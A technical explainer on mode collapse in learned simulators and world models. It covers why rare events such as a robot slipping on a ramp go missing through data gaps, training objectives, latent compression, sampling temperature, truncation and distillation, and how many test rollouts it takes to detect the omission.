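# Mode collapse in learned simulators: rare events that should occur but never appear, and how to detect them

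## What it means for a learned simulator to leave out a rare event

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that learns from recordings how an environment changes. Engineers then run it in place of that environment. Such simulators exist for video games, walking robots, road traffic, conversations with chatbot users and the weather. Many reproduce ordinary behaviour well but hardly ever produce certain rare events that occur in the real environment, such as a fall, a crash or a dropped object. Machine-learning researchers call this mode collapse. It does the most harm when someone trains an agent inside the simulator, because the agent learns to act as if the missing event could not happen.

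### Transitions, rollouts and training inside the model

The basic unit is the transition, which consists of a state, an action, and the state that follows. When an agent takes action a in state s, the real environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the simulator gives this transition a probability of q(s′ | s, a). If the real environment is unavailable, a trusted physics or game engine can supply p instead. Whichever supplies p is the reference environment, against which engineers judge the simulator.

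Even a deterministic world usually looks random in a simulator's data, because the recorded state leaves things out. A wet patch may decide whether a robot slips, but if no sensor reports the water, even the best possible q can only give the slip some probability. A conventional physics simulator also has a transition rule, but engineers wrote it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may therefore come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

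To simulate more than one step, the program draws a next state from q, feeds it back in as the current state, and repeats. The result is called a rollout, and its length is called the horizon. The walking-robot simulator examined in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) produces 100 steps per rollout during training, or two seconds of motion at 50 steps per second.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. To train one inside the simulator, engineers first record transitions from the reference environment and fit q to them. The policy then picks an action, the simulator returns the next state and usually a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many rollouts. The policy is used in the real environment only after this training. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a game-playing agent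 this way, entirely inside a learned model of the game. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes another use of simulators, which is to score candidate actions by their simulated consequences before a robot carries any of them out.

In both uses, an event missing from the rollouts does not affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that a policy can also keep the resulting bias after training, even if it never uses the simulator again.

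### A ramp with one slip in a thousand steps

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a ramp or by a detour. The ramp takes 100 steps and saves 10 units of cost compared with the detour. On each ramp step the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping, and a slip costs 200 and ends the crossing. The chance of a slip somewhere on the ramp is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

so the expected loss is about 0.095 × 200 ≈ 19. Against a saving of 10, the ramp is a bad choice by about 9 units.

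A simulator that has learned everything about the ramp except that robots can slip on it still predicts 99.9% of ramp steps correctly. In that simulator, the ramp is worth the full 10 units, so any competent training algorithm will produce a policy that takes the ramp every time.

A simulator can give the wrong answer even if it produces some slips. The two routes are equally good when the chance of slipping somewhere on the ramp is 5%, or about one slip in 1,950 steps. A simulator that produces slips at half the true rate already makes the ramp look slightly better.

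Average accuracy hides this because slips are so rare. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish population risk, the expected loss over all real data, from tail risk, the expected loss on low-probability data alone. On the ramp, a model that always predicts "no slip" has an error rate of 0.1% over all data and 100% on slips alone.

### Modes, tails and coverage

A mode is a distinct kind of outcome in the true distribution. On the ramp there are two, "keeps its footing" and "slips". The tail of a distribution is its rare and extreme part. Modes and tails can overlap, but they are not the same. Daily rainfall, for example, has no separate kinds of outcome, but it has a tail of extreme downpours that a simulator can leave out.

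The term mode collapse comes mostly from work on generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained to fool a second network. The tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) defines it narrowly, as a generator mapping many different random inputs to the same output. A broader sense is more useful for simulators. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) uses "mode drop (or collapse)" for any generator that covers only parts of the data distribution, and *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) counts a mode as dropped when the model gives it low density, even if the density is not zero. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a way to score generative models, instead uses "mode dropping" for regions with too few generated samples and "mode collapse" for regions with too many, but acknowledges that other researchers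 use the terms differently. In the broad sense, a simulator that never produces a rare event, such as a slip, and one that produces it a hundred times too rarely both suffer from mode collapse.

Coverage, also known as recall, is the share of real outcomes that the model can also produce. *CADMA* states the standard definition as

Recall(P, Q) = E over X drawn from P of 1{X lies in the support of Q},

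where P is the real distribution, Q the generated one, and the support of Q is the set of outcomes that Q can produce at all. The ramp exposes two weaknesses in this number. The slip-free simulator scores 0.999, which looks excellent. And a simulator that slips once in a billion steps scores a perfect 1, since slips are then within its support. For a single rare event E it is more informative to look at the ratio q(E | s, a) / p(E | s, a) in the states and after the actions that matter. A ratio of 1 is correct and a ratio of 0 means complete omission. On the ramp, anything below about a half leads to the wrong decision.

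### Four ways for the slip to go missing

Seeing almost no slips in rollouts of robots crossing the ramp is not enough to tell what has gone wrong. There are at least four possible causes, and they call for different repairs. The table gives illustrative numbers for each, assuming the robot spent a tenth of its recorded time on the ramp and never slips anywhere else.

| Where the slip gets lost | Slips per ramp step in the recording | Probability the model learns | Rate in ramp rollouts | Expected loss from slips, as simulated |
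|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (correct simulator) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 19 |
| In the recording | none | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| In learning | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 |
| In sampling | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | near 0 | near 0 |
| In the link to its cause | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, everywhere | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

A recording can miss the event by chance. If the robot took 1,000 steps on the ramp, the chance that none of them was a slip is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The event can also be missing because a careful operator avoided the ramp or engineers kept only successful runs. *Deep SPI* (2025), on improving policies safely with world models, notes more generally that engineers can be sure of a model's average accuracy only on the data that some earlier policy collected, and that the model may become unreliable when a new policy behaves differently.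 Even a large dataset may not cover the new behavior, since thousands of views of the ramp may include very few attempts to climb it. Singh's robot never falls in its recording and almost never falls in the simulators trained on that recording.

*WorldGuide* (2026) concludes that a world model must see failed attempts to capture the full range of transitions, and that its predictions otherwise tend to revert to successful outcomes. This is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents Prophet, a robot simulator whose final training stage used only successful demonstrations. Prophet still generated realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target. The evidence is a set of example rollouts, which show that such failures can appear but not that they appear as often as they should.

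Sometimes the data contain the slips at the right rate, but the trained model q gives them far too little probability. Inspecting the dataset won't reveal this fault, because it arose in training. To find it, an engineer has to compute the probability q gives to each recorded slip.

The loss can also come after learning, from how the program draws its samples, and retraining would not fix it. A program that always takes the most likely next state will never produce a slip, however well the model has learned the odds. Ha and Schmidhuber saw something similar when they set the randomness of their simulated game very low and its monsters stopped shooting fireballs. Huang (2026) makes a similar point about planning in *MDN-VJEPA*: the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses its full distribution or only the average.

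The last possibility is the easiest to miss because the overall slip rate is still correct. Because a tenth of all steps are on the ramp, the recording as a whole contains one slip per 10,000 steps. A simulator that spreads slips evenly over the ramp and the flat floor reproduces that rate exactly. But in the simulator, the chance of slipping on the ramp is about 1% instead of 9.5% and the expected loss there is 2 instead of 19, so the ramp looks attractive again.

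A simulator can also lose the link between actions and rare events. If a robot slips only when it steps fast, the simulator may produce slips at random regardless of the robot's speed, and a policy trained in it would not learn to slow down to avoid them. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such predictions "action-marginalized": the simulated future looks plausible but barely depends on the action. They test for this by shuffling the actions among the recorded examples and measuring how much the prediction error changes. If the error hardly changes, the model was making little use of the actions.

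### Blurred averages, invented events and self-training

Blurring possible outcomes into an average is a different fault from mode collapse, but it can also leave out rare events. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) explains that a model that must give one answer learns the conditional mean, the average of all possible next outcomes, if its training penalises squared error, and the median if it penalises absolute error. Huang gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of those routes runs through the obstacle.

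When a simulator averages common outcomes, the result tends to be visibly blurred. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) reports that its simulator of the game *Boxing* blurred the unpredictable opponent across possible positions when it generated each frame in a single step. Generating the frame in several steps gave a sharp picture of one possible move. Huang measured the difference on a test problem with two well-separated futures, using energy distance, which is zero when the predicted and true distributions match. A single-point prediction scored 0.87, a single bell curve 0.19, and a mixture of two bell curves 0.002. Both futures in that test were common, but when one is rare, the average looks almost the same as the common outcome. If an upright robot has a tilt of 0° and a fallen one a tilt of 90°, the mean prediction on the ramp is 0.09° and the median is exactly 0°, and neither value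 would make anyone suspect that the robot can fall.

In mode collapse, q is near zero where p is not. A simulator can also make the opposite error and invent events, so that q is substantial where p is near zero. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination in a world model as a predicted next state with negligible probability under the true transition. It distinguishes states that no action could bring about from states that a different action could have brought about. Hansen and Wang give an example from *Pong*, where the ball teleports back into play after a point.

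Even a perfect detector for such errors will not find a missing slip, because it checks the predictions the simulator makes, and "the robot keeps its footing" is valid at every step. The only error is in how often the robot slips. One gap in the data can make a simulator both leave out a real outcome and produce an impossible one. *Diffusion for World Modeling* also describes a simulator of the shooting game *Counter-Strike* in which players can jump again in mid-air, because repeated jumps were too rare in the recorded play for the model to learn that the game ignores them.

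*A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) examines both mode collapse, which can occur in a single model trained once on real data, and model collapse, which occurs when successive models train on their predecessors' output. The two terms overlap in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including the disappearance of modes and the disappearance of tails.

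One result from that field shows how counting rare events can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained a generator of small clothing pictures on a mix of real images and its own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share and borderline pictures had entered the category. Likewise, a simulator's count of "slips" could hold steady while harmless stumbles replace the real falls.

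### Model exploitation

A training algorithm tries out many policies and keeps those that earn a high simulated reward. A policy can earn a high reward because it is good, or because it reaches situations where the simulator's errors raise its reward. Optimisation therefore moves policies toward these errors, which is called model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J_p(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in reality and J_q(π) its expected total reward in the simulator. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

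J_p(π) > J_p(π′) and J_q(π′) > J_q(π).

The simulator reverses which policy is better. The detour is worth 0 in both reality and the slip-free simulator, but the ramp is worth about −9 in reality and +10 in the simulator. The paper proves that if policies may change from one time step to the next, such a reversal always exists unless all policies rank the same in both environments or all policies have the same value in one of them. The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. Training can easily find a reversal caused by a missing penalty, because every simulated trip over the ramp gains 10 units and none incurs the 200-unit penalty.

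## How training and sampling remove rare events

### Events missing from the recording

If an event occurs in a fraction p of runs, then n independent recorded runs contain no example of it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

For the ramp recording in the previous section, np was 1 and the chance of missing the event was about 37%. When there are many kinds of rare event, a recording can miss many of them. If a robot can have 50 kinds of accident, each occurring in one run in 1,000, a recording of 1,000 runs will lack about 18 of the 50 on average, and a recording of 2,000 runs will still lack about 7.

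Skilled behaviour makes accidents rarer, which lowers p. If the robot's operator has only a tenth as many accidents, the chance that 1,000 runs include no accident of a given kind rises from 37% to 90%, and the recording will lack about 45 of the 50 kinds.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs recorded together often aren't. Suppose a robot slips only in wet weather, and one day in ten is wet. For five days of recording, n is then 5, the number of days, however many steps the robot takes each day, and there is a 59% chance that none of those days is wet.

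A model may fill some gaps in its training data by generalising, but it isn't guaranteed to fill the right ones. Yang (2022) points out in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* that a model flexible enough to fit any distribution will reproduce only the training sample if it is trained for long enough.

### Averages and single bell curves

Now suppose the recording is large and contains the event at the right rate. Take a moment at which a robot stays upright, with a tilt of 0°, 99% of the time and falls, to a tilt of 90°, 1% of the time. If a model must predict a single tilt m, its expected squared error is

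E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − m)²,

where Y is the true tilt. The model cannot change the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, when m equals E[Y], so the best prediction is the conditional mean, here 0.9°. This holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and more data only makes the model more certain of 0.9°.

Predicting a distribution helps only if the distribution has a suitable shape. Many simulators predict a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean m and standard deviation s, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded tilt y, which Yang writes out as

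(y − m)² / (2s²) + ½ log(2πs²).

If engineers fix s in advance, this is squared error again, apart from constants. If the model can adjust s, the best fit has a mean of 0.9° and a standard deviation of about 9°. Draws from that curve exceed 45° about once in 2.3 million steps, while the real robot falls once in 100. Nearly a third of the draws are more than 9° from the mean, a tilt the real robot almost never has except when it falls. Rollouts from a single bell curve therefore contain almost no falls and many wobbles that the real robot does not make. A mixture of two bell curves could represent both outcomes.

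Diffusion models generate a state by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They also train on squared error, yet they can represent separate outcomes. The network learns to predict the average clean outcome given a noisy version of it, which *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* writes as a conditional expectation. When the noise is heavy, that average is close to 0.9°. As the noise shrinks, it becomes easier to tell which outcome the noisy value came from, and the prediction moves toward 0° or 90°. With enough steps, a perfectly trained model produces falls 1% of the time, but with a single step from pure noise it produces only the average. Researchers disagree about how much averaging weakens the extremes in learned weather models.

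### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Even a model that can represent both outcomes may not learn both, because that depends on how strongly the training objective penalises a missing one. The usual measure of the gap between a true distribution p and a model's distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

- forward KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]
- reverse KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

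Forward KL averages over real outcomes, while reverse KL averages over the model's own outcomes. Maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability the model gives to the recorded data, minimises forward KL in the limit of unlimited data.

The table shows both for the robot that falls 1% of the time. The last two columns show how strongly each objective pushes the fall probability back up, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of a fall, the quantity a network typically outputs.

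| Probability the simulator gives a fall | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Upward push, forward | Upward push, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.0067 | 0.0090 | 0.0023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0 |

As the simulated probability of a fall approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, whereas reverse KL levels off at −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The push to make falls more likely stays near 0.01 under forward KL but shrinks to zero under reverse KL, so training with reverse KL does almost nothing to restore falls once the simulator has nearly stopped producing them.

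Both objectives are zero only at the correct rate, so a flexible model with perfect training would learn how often the robot falls under either. Reverse KL removes rare events when the model is too limited to represent everything. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, considers a true distribution made of non-overlapping components with weights π₁, π₂ and so on, and a model that can reproduce only one of them. It proves that reverse KL is exactly −log πᵢ when the model keeps component i, so it is always lowest for the most common component. For the robot, reverse KL is 0.01 if the model keeps only "upright" and 4.6 if it keeps only "fallen".

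Training can also get stuck in a state that misses part of the target, even when the model is flexible enough to fit all of it. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, studied a linear model trained to map several clusters of points onto the same number of target clusters, which a rotation would do exactly. Under reverse KL, some random initializations led to a stable state in which two clusters landed on one target and another target received none. The model's equations are simple enough to show that such states are fixed points of training. The clusters were equally common, so rarity was not the cause.

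Generative adversarial networks have a similar weakness. They train a generator against a discriminator, a second network that judges whether a sample is real. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that, with a perfect discriminator, the usual generator update follows the gradient of reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the gap between two distributions. The paper concludes that the generator is penalised very little for dropping a mode. In the robot example, suppose the simulator never produces falls but is otherwise accurate. A perfect discriminator shown equal numbers of real and simulated steps could tell them apart only when it saw a fall, so it would be right just 50.5% of the time.

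*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* describes a 2017 proof that discriminators of feasible size cannot in general detect dropped modes, and that a fully trained generator may then lack exponentially many modes.

Solvable models show how the competition between the two networks can itself cause collapse. In *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022) replaced the generator with 2,000 moving points that had to imitate eight small clusters arranged in a circle. When each point followed the discriminator's signal independently, the points spread over all eight clusters. In a second run, each point also responded to the signals at the other points, with a fifth of the weight it gave to its own, and all the points moved together from cluster to cluster. The architecture sets the strength of this coupling in very wide networks.

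Yang gives an even simpler case, in which the generator controls only the width of a uniform distribution. Without regularisation, the width oscillates around the correct value. If it starts at twice the correct value or more, it reaches zero, and every output is then the same point. These toy models prove that such mechanisms exist, but not that they explain any particular failure in a large simulator.

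### An event that supplies a tiny share of the loss

Likelihood training keeps a simulator from giving falls a probability of exactly zero, because one recorded fall would then make the loss infinite. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* goes further and argues that likelihood training effectively rules out mode dropping and guarantees full recall, but it gives little protection against a probability that is far too small. In the table, a simulator whose falls are 100 times too rare has a forward KL of only 0.036 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural).

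On the ramp from the previous section, the true slip rate was 1 in 1,000 steps, and one of the faulty simulators had learned 1 in 50,000. Correcting that error would lower the loss by about 0.003 nats per ramp step. If the same simulator predicts a joint angle with a bell curve, reducing the typical error in that one angle by 0.3% lowers the loss by the same amount. A robot has many joints and a video frame has many thousands of pixels, so a model can keep improving in small ways like this for a long time without learning about slips.

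Training also usually proceeds in batches of examples, few of which contain a slip. If a batch contains 256 steps and slips make up one step in 10,000 of the recording, a slip turns up about once every 39 batches, and the updates in between fit the network to steps without slips.

Brandon and colleagues derived how long a small mode takes to learn under flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also trains on squared error. Their linear model had no stable collapsed state under this objective, but a two-layer version learned the modes one after another, largest first. The time needed to learn a mode that made up a fraction π of the data was proportional to 1/π. In a small nonlinear network, they measured a weaker dependence, with time proportional to π^(−0.72), when the smallest mode made up 4% to 16% of the data. Models trained on images of handwritten digits showed similar scaling.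 If the measured relationship held far outside that range, a mode that made up 0.1% of the data would take about 14 times as long to learn as one that made up 4%. The linear theory predicts 40 times as long. A simulator whose training ends too early lacks the mode, even though the objective doesn't prevent the simulator from learning it.

Longer training leads to memorisation. Yang shows that several simplified generative models come closest to the true distribution partway through training, before they start to copy the recording. The best time to stop for the whole distribution may come before a small mode has appeared. Guarantees about the whole distribution also don't ensure that the model learns a small mode. Yang's informal estimate for diffusion models is that the forward KL error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of samples. A million samples reduce that factor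 only to 0.1, which leaves ample room for an error of 0.003.

### Small objects that disappear from the compressed state

Many simulators first compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and then predict how the latent state changes. The network that compresses the image usually learns by reconstructing it, and an object that covers few pixels contributes little to the reconstruction error. *Dreaming* (2020) calls the result "object vanishing" and illustrates it with Dreamer, an agent that learns inside such a simulator. Small or thin objects that mattered to the task did not appear in their correct positions in the reconstructed images.

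*Pong* is an extreme case because the game depends on a very small ball. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) tested a trained agent on reconstructed frames. The agent scored much lower with an ordinary variational autoencoder, a common type of compressing network, than with a version that gave extra weight to the parts of the image that affected the agent's decisions. The standard reconstruction loss gave little weight to the ball. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) describes a worse outcome in an Atari simulator trained on reconstruction, where the decoded images left out the foreground completely and most states had nearly the same encoding.

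Such losses affect rare events in two ways. First, a rare event that is also small in the image makes up a tiny share of all pixels. An object that covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image and appears in 1% of frames accounts for about one pixel in 100,000. Second, a small object can cause a large event, such as a pebble that makes a robot fall. Once the latent state no longer records the pebble, the simulator can't connect the fall to its cause, even if falls still occur at the correct rate.

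### Smooth generators and heavy tails

Some rare events are extreme values of a quantity such as rainfall, and a mathematical theorem limits how well common generators can produce them. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Most generators turn Gaussian noise z into an output T(z) with a Lipschitz function, meaning that moving z by one unit moves the output by at most some fixed amount L. To produce an output larger than r, the noise must then be large too:

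P(|T(z)| > r) ≤ P(|z| > (r − |T(0)|) / L).

The right-hand side falls as fast as a stretched Gaussian tail. This let Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) prove, in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, that a Lipschitz function of light-tailed noise always has a light tail. They also trained Real-NVP, a generator of this type, on heavy-tailed data. A coefficient that is larger for heavier tails was 0.81 for the data, but 0.15 for both the noise and the trained generator.

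A generator that only stretches Gaussian noise can make extreme events far too rare. Suppose a storm of a certain size has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each doubling in size makes storms eight times rarer. A storm twice that size then has a probability of 1 in 8,000. A generator scaled to match the 1-in-1,000 storm gives the larger one a probability of about 1 in 3 billion.

An obvious remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) uses noise from Student's t distribution, and *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion with Denoising Lévy Probabilistic Models* (2024) uses Lévy noise, whose occasional large jumps might also help the model find poorly represented modes. One theoretical difficulty is that quantities in the same environment can have different tails. *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) proves that if the noise has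 equally heavy tails in every direction, so does the output of any invertible generator that is Lipschitz both ways.

In practice, heavy-tailed noise has done poorly on rare classes. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) trained several models on small photographs in 100 classes, the largest with ten times as many pictures as the smallest. A standard model with Gaussian noise generated only 56% of the rare classes' proper share, and the heavy-tailed Lévy and Student-t models generated 11% and 6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the measure leaves out low-quality images, so some of the missing share may be bad pictures rather than absent ones.

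Cherkaoui and colleagues use error bounds to argue that heavy-tailed noise can give generation a more accurate starting point, but that errors in the learned denoising steps accumulate over the process and may outweigh that advantage. On synthetic heavy-tailed data with 150 dimensions, Gaussian models also matched the tail better than the heavy-tailed ones at levels as extreme as 1 in 10,000. This is consistent with the theorem by Jaini and colleagues, which concerns the limit of ever larger values, because a generator with a steep enough slope can match a heavy tail up to any chosen size. But on one-dimensional wildfire size data, both heavy-tailed models recovered meaningful tail behaviour.

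Transforming the data also avoids the theorem's limit. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, replaces each value x with sign(x) · log(1 + |x|), trains an ordinary flow-matching model on the result, and reverses the transformation after sampling. The logarithm turns a heavy tail into a roughly exponential one, which the model can learn. The reverse step uses an exponential outside the network, so the Lipschitz limit does not apply to it. In 2,880 runs on synthetic data, this was the only method tested that never diverged severely.

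These results concern extreme values, so they don't apply directly to a slip, which is a separate outcome. Smoothness causes a different problem for slips. Noise values form a continuous range, so a continuous generator that produces tilts of both 0° and 90° must also produce the tilts in between. It can keep these false states rare only if its output changes very steeply with the noise. A generator that never produces the fall avoids them altogether. Objectives such as reverse KL favour that solution because they penalise false states heavily and missing ones lightly.

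### Too few directions to keep modes apart

The rank of a layer's weights is the number of independent directions in which the layer can act. In the linear model that Brandon and colleagues trained with reverse KL, moving each cluster to its own target required a rotation that used two directions. Runs that ended with lower-rank weights merged more clusters, because the model squeezed clusters together where it lacked a rotation to separate them. The low rank resulted from training, since the network could represent all the rotations.

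A network's design can also limit which variations it reproduces. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* analyses a small network that captures detailed structure in only as many directions as it has hidden units and fills the remaining directions with Gaussian noise. When a version with two hidden units learned a distribution based on handwritten sevens, it picked up one direction first, and the horizontal bar that some people draw through a seven appeared only after it had learned the second. Even at the end of training, the generated images varied much less than the originals. According to the paper's equations, the variation within each mode shrinks because the connection that carries the input directly to the output is weak. The strength of that connection depends on the average variance of the data over all directions, which is small for images because a few directions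 vary a lot and most hardly vary at all.

### Temperature, truncation and guidance

A program that draws samples from a trained model often changes the model's probabilities to get cleaner results. Temperature is the most common adjustment. If the model gives outcome i the probability qᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses

qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two outcomes, the formula raises the odds of the rarer one to the power 1/T. If a fall has a 1% probability, setting T = 0.5 changes its odds from 1:99 to 1:9,801, which lowers its probability to about 0.01%. The next table gives the result for three rare outcomes, each with one common alternative.

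| Temperature | A 10% outcome becomes | A 1% outcome becomes | A 0.1% outcome becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 19% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 0.60% | 0.046% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 0.14% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of rarer outcomes by a larger factor. At T = 0.5, the 10% outcome becomes about 8 times rarer and the 0.1% outcome about 1,000 times rarer. Even a small adjustment can change a decision. At T = 0.9, slips on the ramp fall from 1 in 1,000 steps to about 1 in 2,150, which makes the ramp look better than the detour. Raising the temperature above 1 does not repair a simulator that underestimates several events, because it changes each event's probability by a different factor and also makes the simulator's errors more frequent.

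Truncated sampling can remove rare events entirely. Simulators that write each state as a series of tokens, as language models do with text, often use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 95%. If one token decides whether a robot falls and "upright" has a probability of 99%, the simulator never samples "fallen". Whether a rare event can occur therefore depends on how the simulator divides it into tokens. An event with a probability of 0.1% disappears if one token decides it, but keeps its correct rate if it requires three successive tokens with a probability of 10% each, against a 90% alternative, because the 95% threshold keeps both options at every step.

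Image generators often truncate differently, by limiting the starting noise. In the falling robot example, a diffusion model that draws its randomness only at the start maps larger noise values to larger tilts, so all the falls come from the top 1% of noise values, which are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A program that discards noise beyond 2 standard deviations will never show a fall.

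Guidance makes a diffusion model's output fit a condition c, such as a text prompt or an action, more closely. In its usual form it aims, approximately, at a distribution proportional to

q(x | c)^w · q(x)^(1 − w),

where w is the guidance strength and w = 1 means no guidance. The effect on a rare event depends on how the condition changes its probability. Suppose falls have a probability of 1% when the prompt describes a robot crossing a ramp, and 2% without a prompt. At w = 3, guidance cuts the probability of a fall on the ramp to about 0.25%. If falls have a probability of only 0.5% without the prompt, guidance raises it to about 4%. Guidance exaggerates whatever the condition makes more likely, so it tends to remove accidents when the prompts describe success.

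These calculations from the formulas are exact for temperature and top-p sampling. They are approximate for guidance, because practical samplers do not draw exactly from the target distribution. In one case in their comparison, Cherkaoui and colleagues changed only the sampling method, using two standard methods of removing noise with the same trained network. One method recovered 56% of the rare classes' share and the other 47%. With about 2,000 generated pictures per method, part of that difference could be chance.

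### Video simulators distilled to a few steps

Large video generators need many denoising steps per clip, which makes them too slow to respond to an agent in real time. Engineers therefore distil them by training a "student" model to match the original "teacher" in a few steps. A widely used method, Distribution Matching Distillation, minimises reverse KL. The student generates a clip and the program adds noise to it. The teacher then estimates how to change the noisy clip to make it more likely under the teacher's distribution, a second network does the same for the student's distribution, and the difference between the two estimates determines the student's update. Every clip comes from the student, so if it never generates a rare event such as a fall, neither network evaluates one.

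*Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained this way lose much of the teacher's diversity, and attributes this to reverse KL. The paper states that a dropped mode incurs no penalty in the region where it is missing. The total loss does rise slightly, as the robot example showed, but the paper is right that the gradient does almost nothing to help the student recover the mode. Adding outside videos to the objective restored diversity in the paper's experiments, which fits this explanation, although the videos also supplied new information.

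The same method turns video generators into simulators that users can steer. In *BiWM*, Rui, Mao and colleagues (2026) built such simulators from several open video models, the largest with 22 billion parameters. They warn that the distillation objective alone makes scene dynamics collapse, so they add a forward-KL term. *DistillAlign* (2026) lists several other groups that have changed the objective for similar reasons.

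These studies are evidence that distilled video models show less variety and less motion than they should. They cover qualities such as scene composition, camera movement and image quality, but do not compare how often a specified accident occurs with its true rate. Distillation may also remove falls, crashes and dropped objects from large video simulators, but this is still a conjecture, though a well-motivated one. If it does, engineers will have to test the distilled simulator itself, because tests of the teacher will not reveal the loss.

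## How much testing it takes to notice a missing event

No single rollout can show that an event is missing. An engineer has to run many rollouts, count how often the event occurs, and compare that with how often it occurs in reality. Simple statistics give the minimum number of rollouts that any test needs.

### Seeing an event at least once

Like a recording, a set of N independent test rollouts misses an event of rate r with probability (1 − r)^N. To keep that probability below d, the engineer needs

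N ≥ ln(1/d) / (−ln(1 − r)) ≈ ln(1/d) / r.

For an event that occurs once in 1,000 steps and a 5% risk of missing it, ln(1/d) is about 3, so N is about 3,000. Lowering the risk to 1% raises N to about 4,600. On the ramp, where the robot slips once in 1,000 steps, 3,000 steps is 30 crossings. If the robot spends only a tenth of its time there, the test takes 30,000 steps, unless the engineer starts each rollout at the foot of the ramp.

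The same formula can also bound the rate of an event that never appears. If n rollouts contain no example of the event, its rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). Zero slips in 3,000 simulated steps means the simulator probably slips less than once in 1,000 steps, but its rate could be 1 in 2,000 or zero. Zero slips in 59 real crossings would put the chance of slipping below 5% per crossing, the threshold below which the ramp is worth taking.

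Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, applied these formulas to board-game simulators that a language model writes as code. Each simulator is tested on random games and accepted if all its predictions match the true rules. In one small chess-like game, a tie-break rule decides about 2.5% of random games, so a test of 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time.

The reverse bound covers all errors together. If the program passes N random games, then with confidence 1 − d, the chance that another random game runs into any error is at most ln(1/d)/N. This holds only if the programmer finishes the program before drawing the test games, because a program written using those games may simply fit them. If the same games are used for writing and testing, Aguilar Martín's bound for a program of up to 10,000 bits rises from about 3/N to about 6,900/N at 95% confidence.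 Limiting errors to 1 game in 1,000 would then take about 7 million games instead of 3,000.

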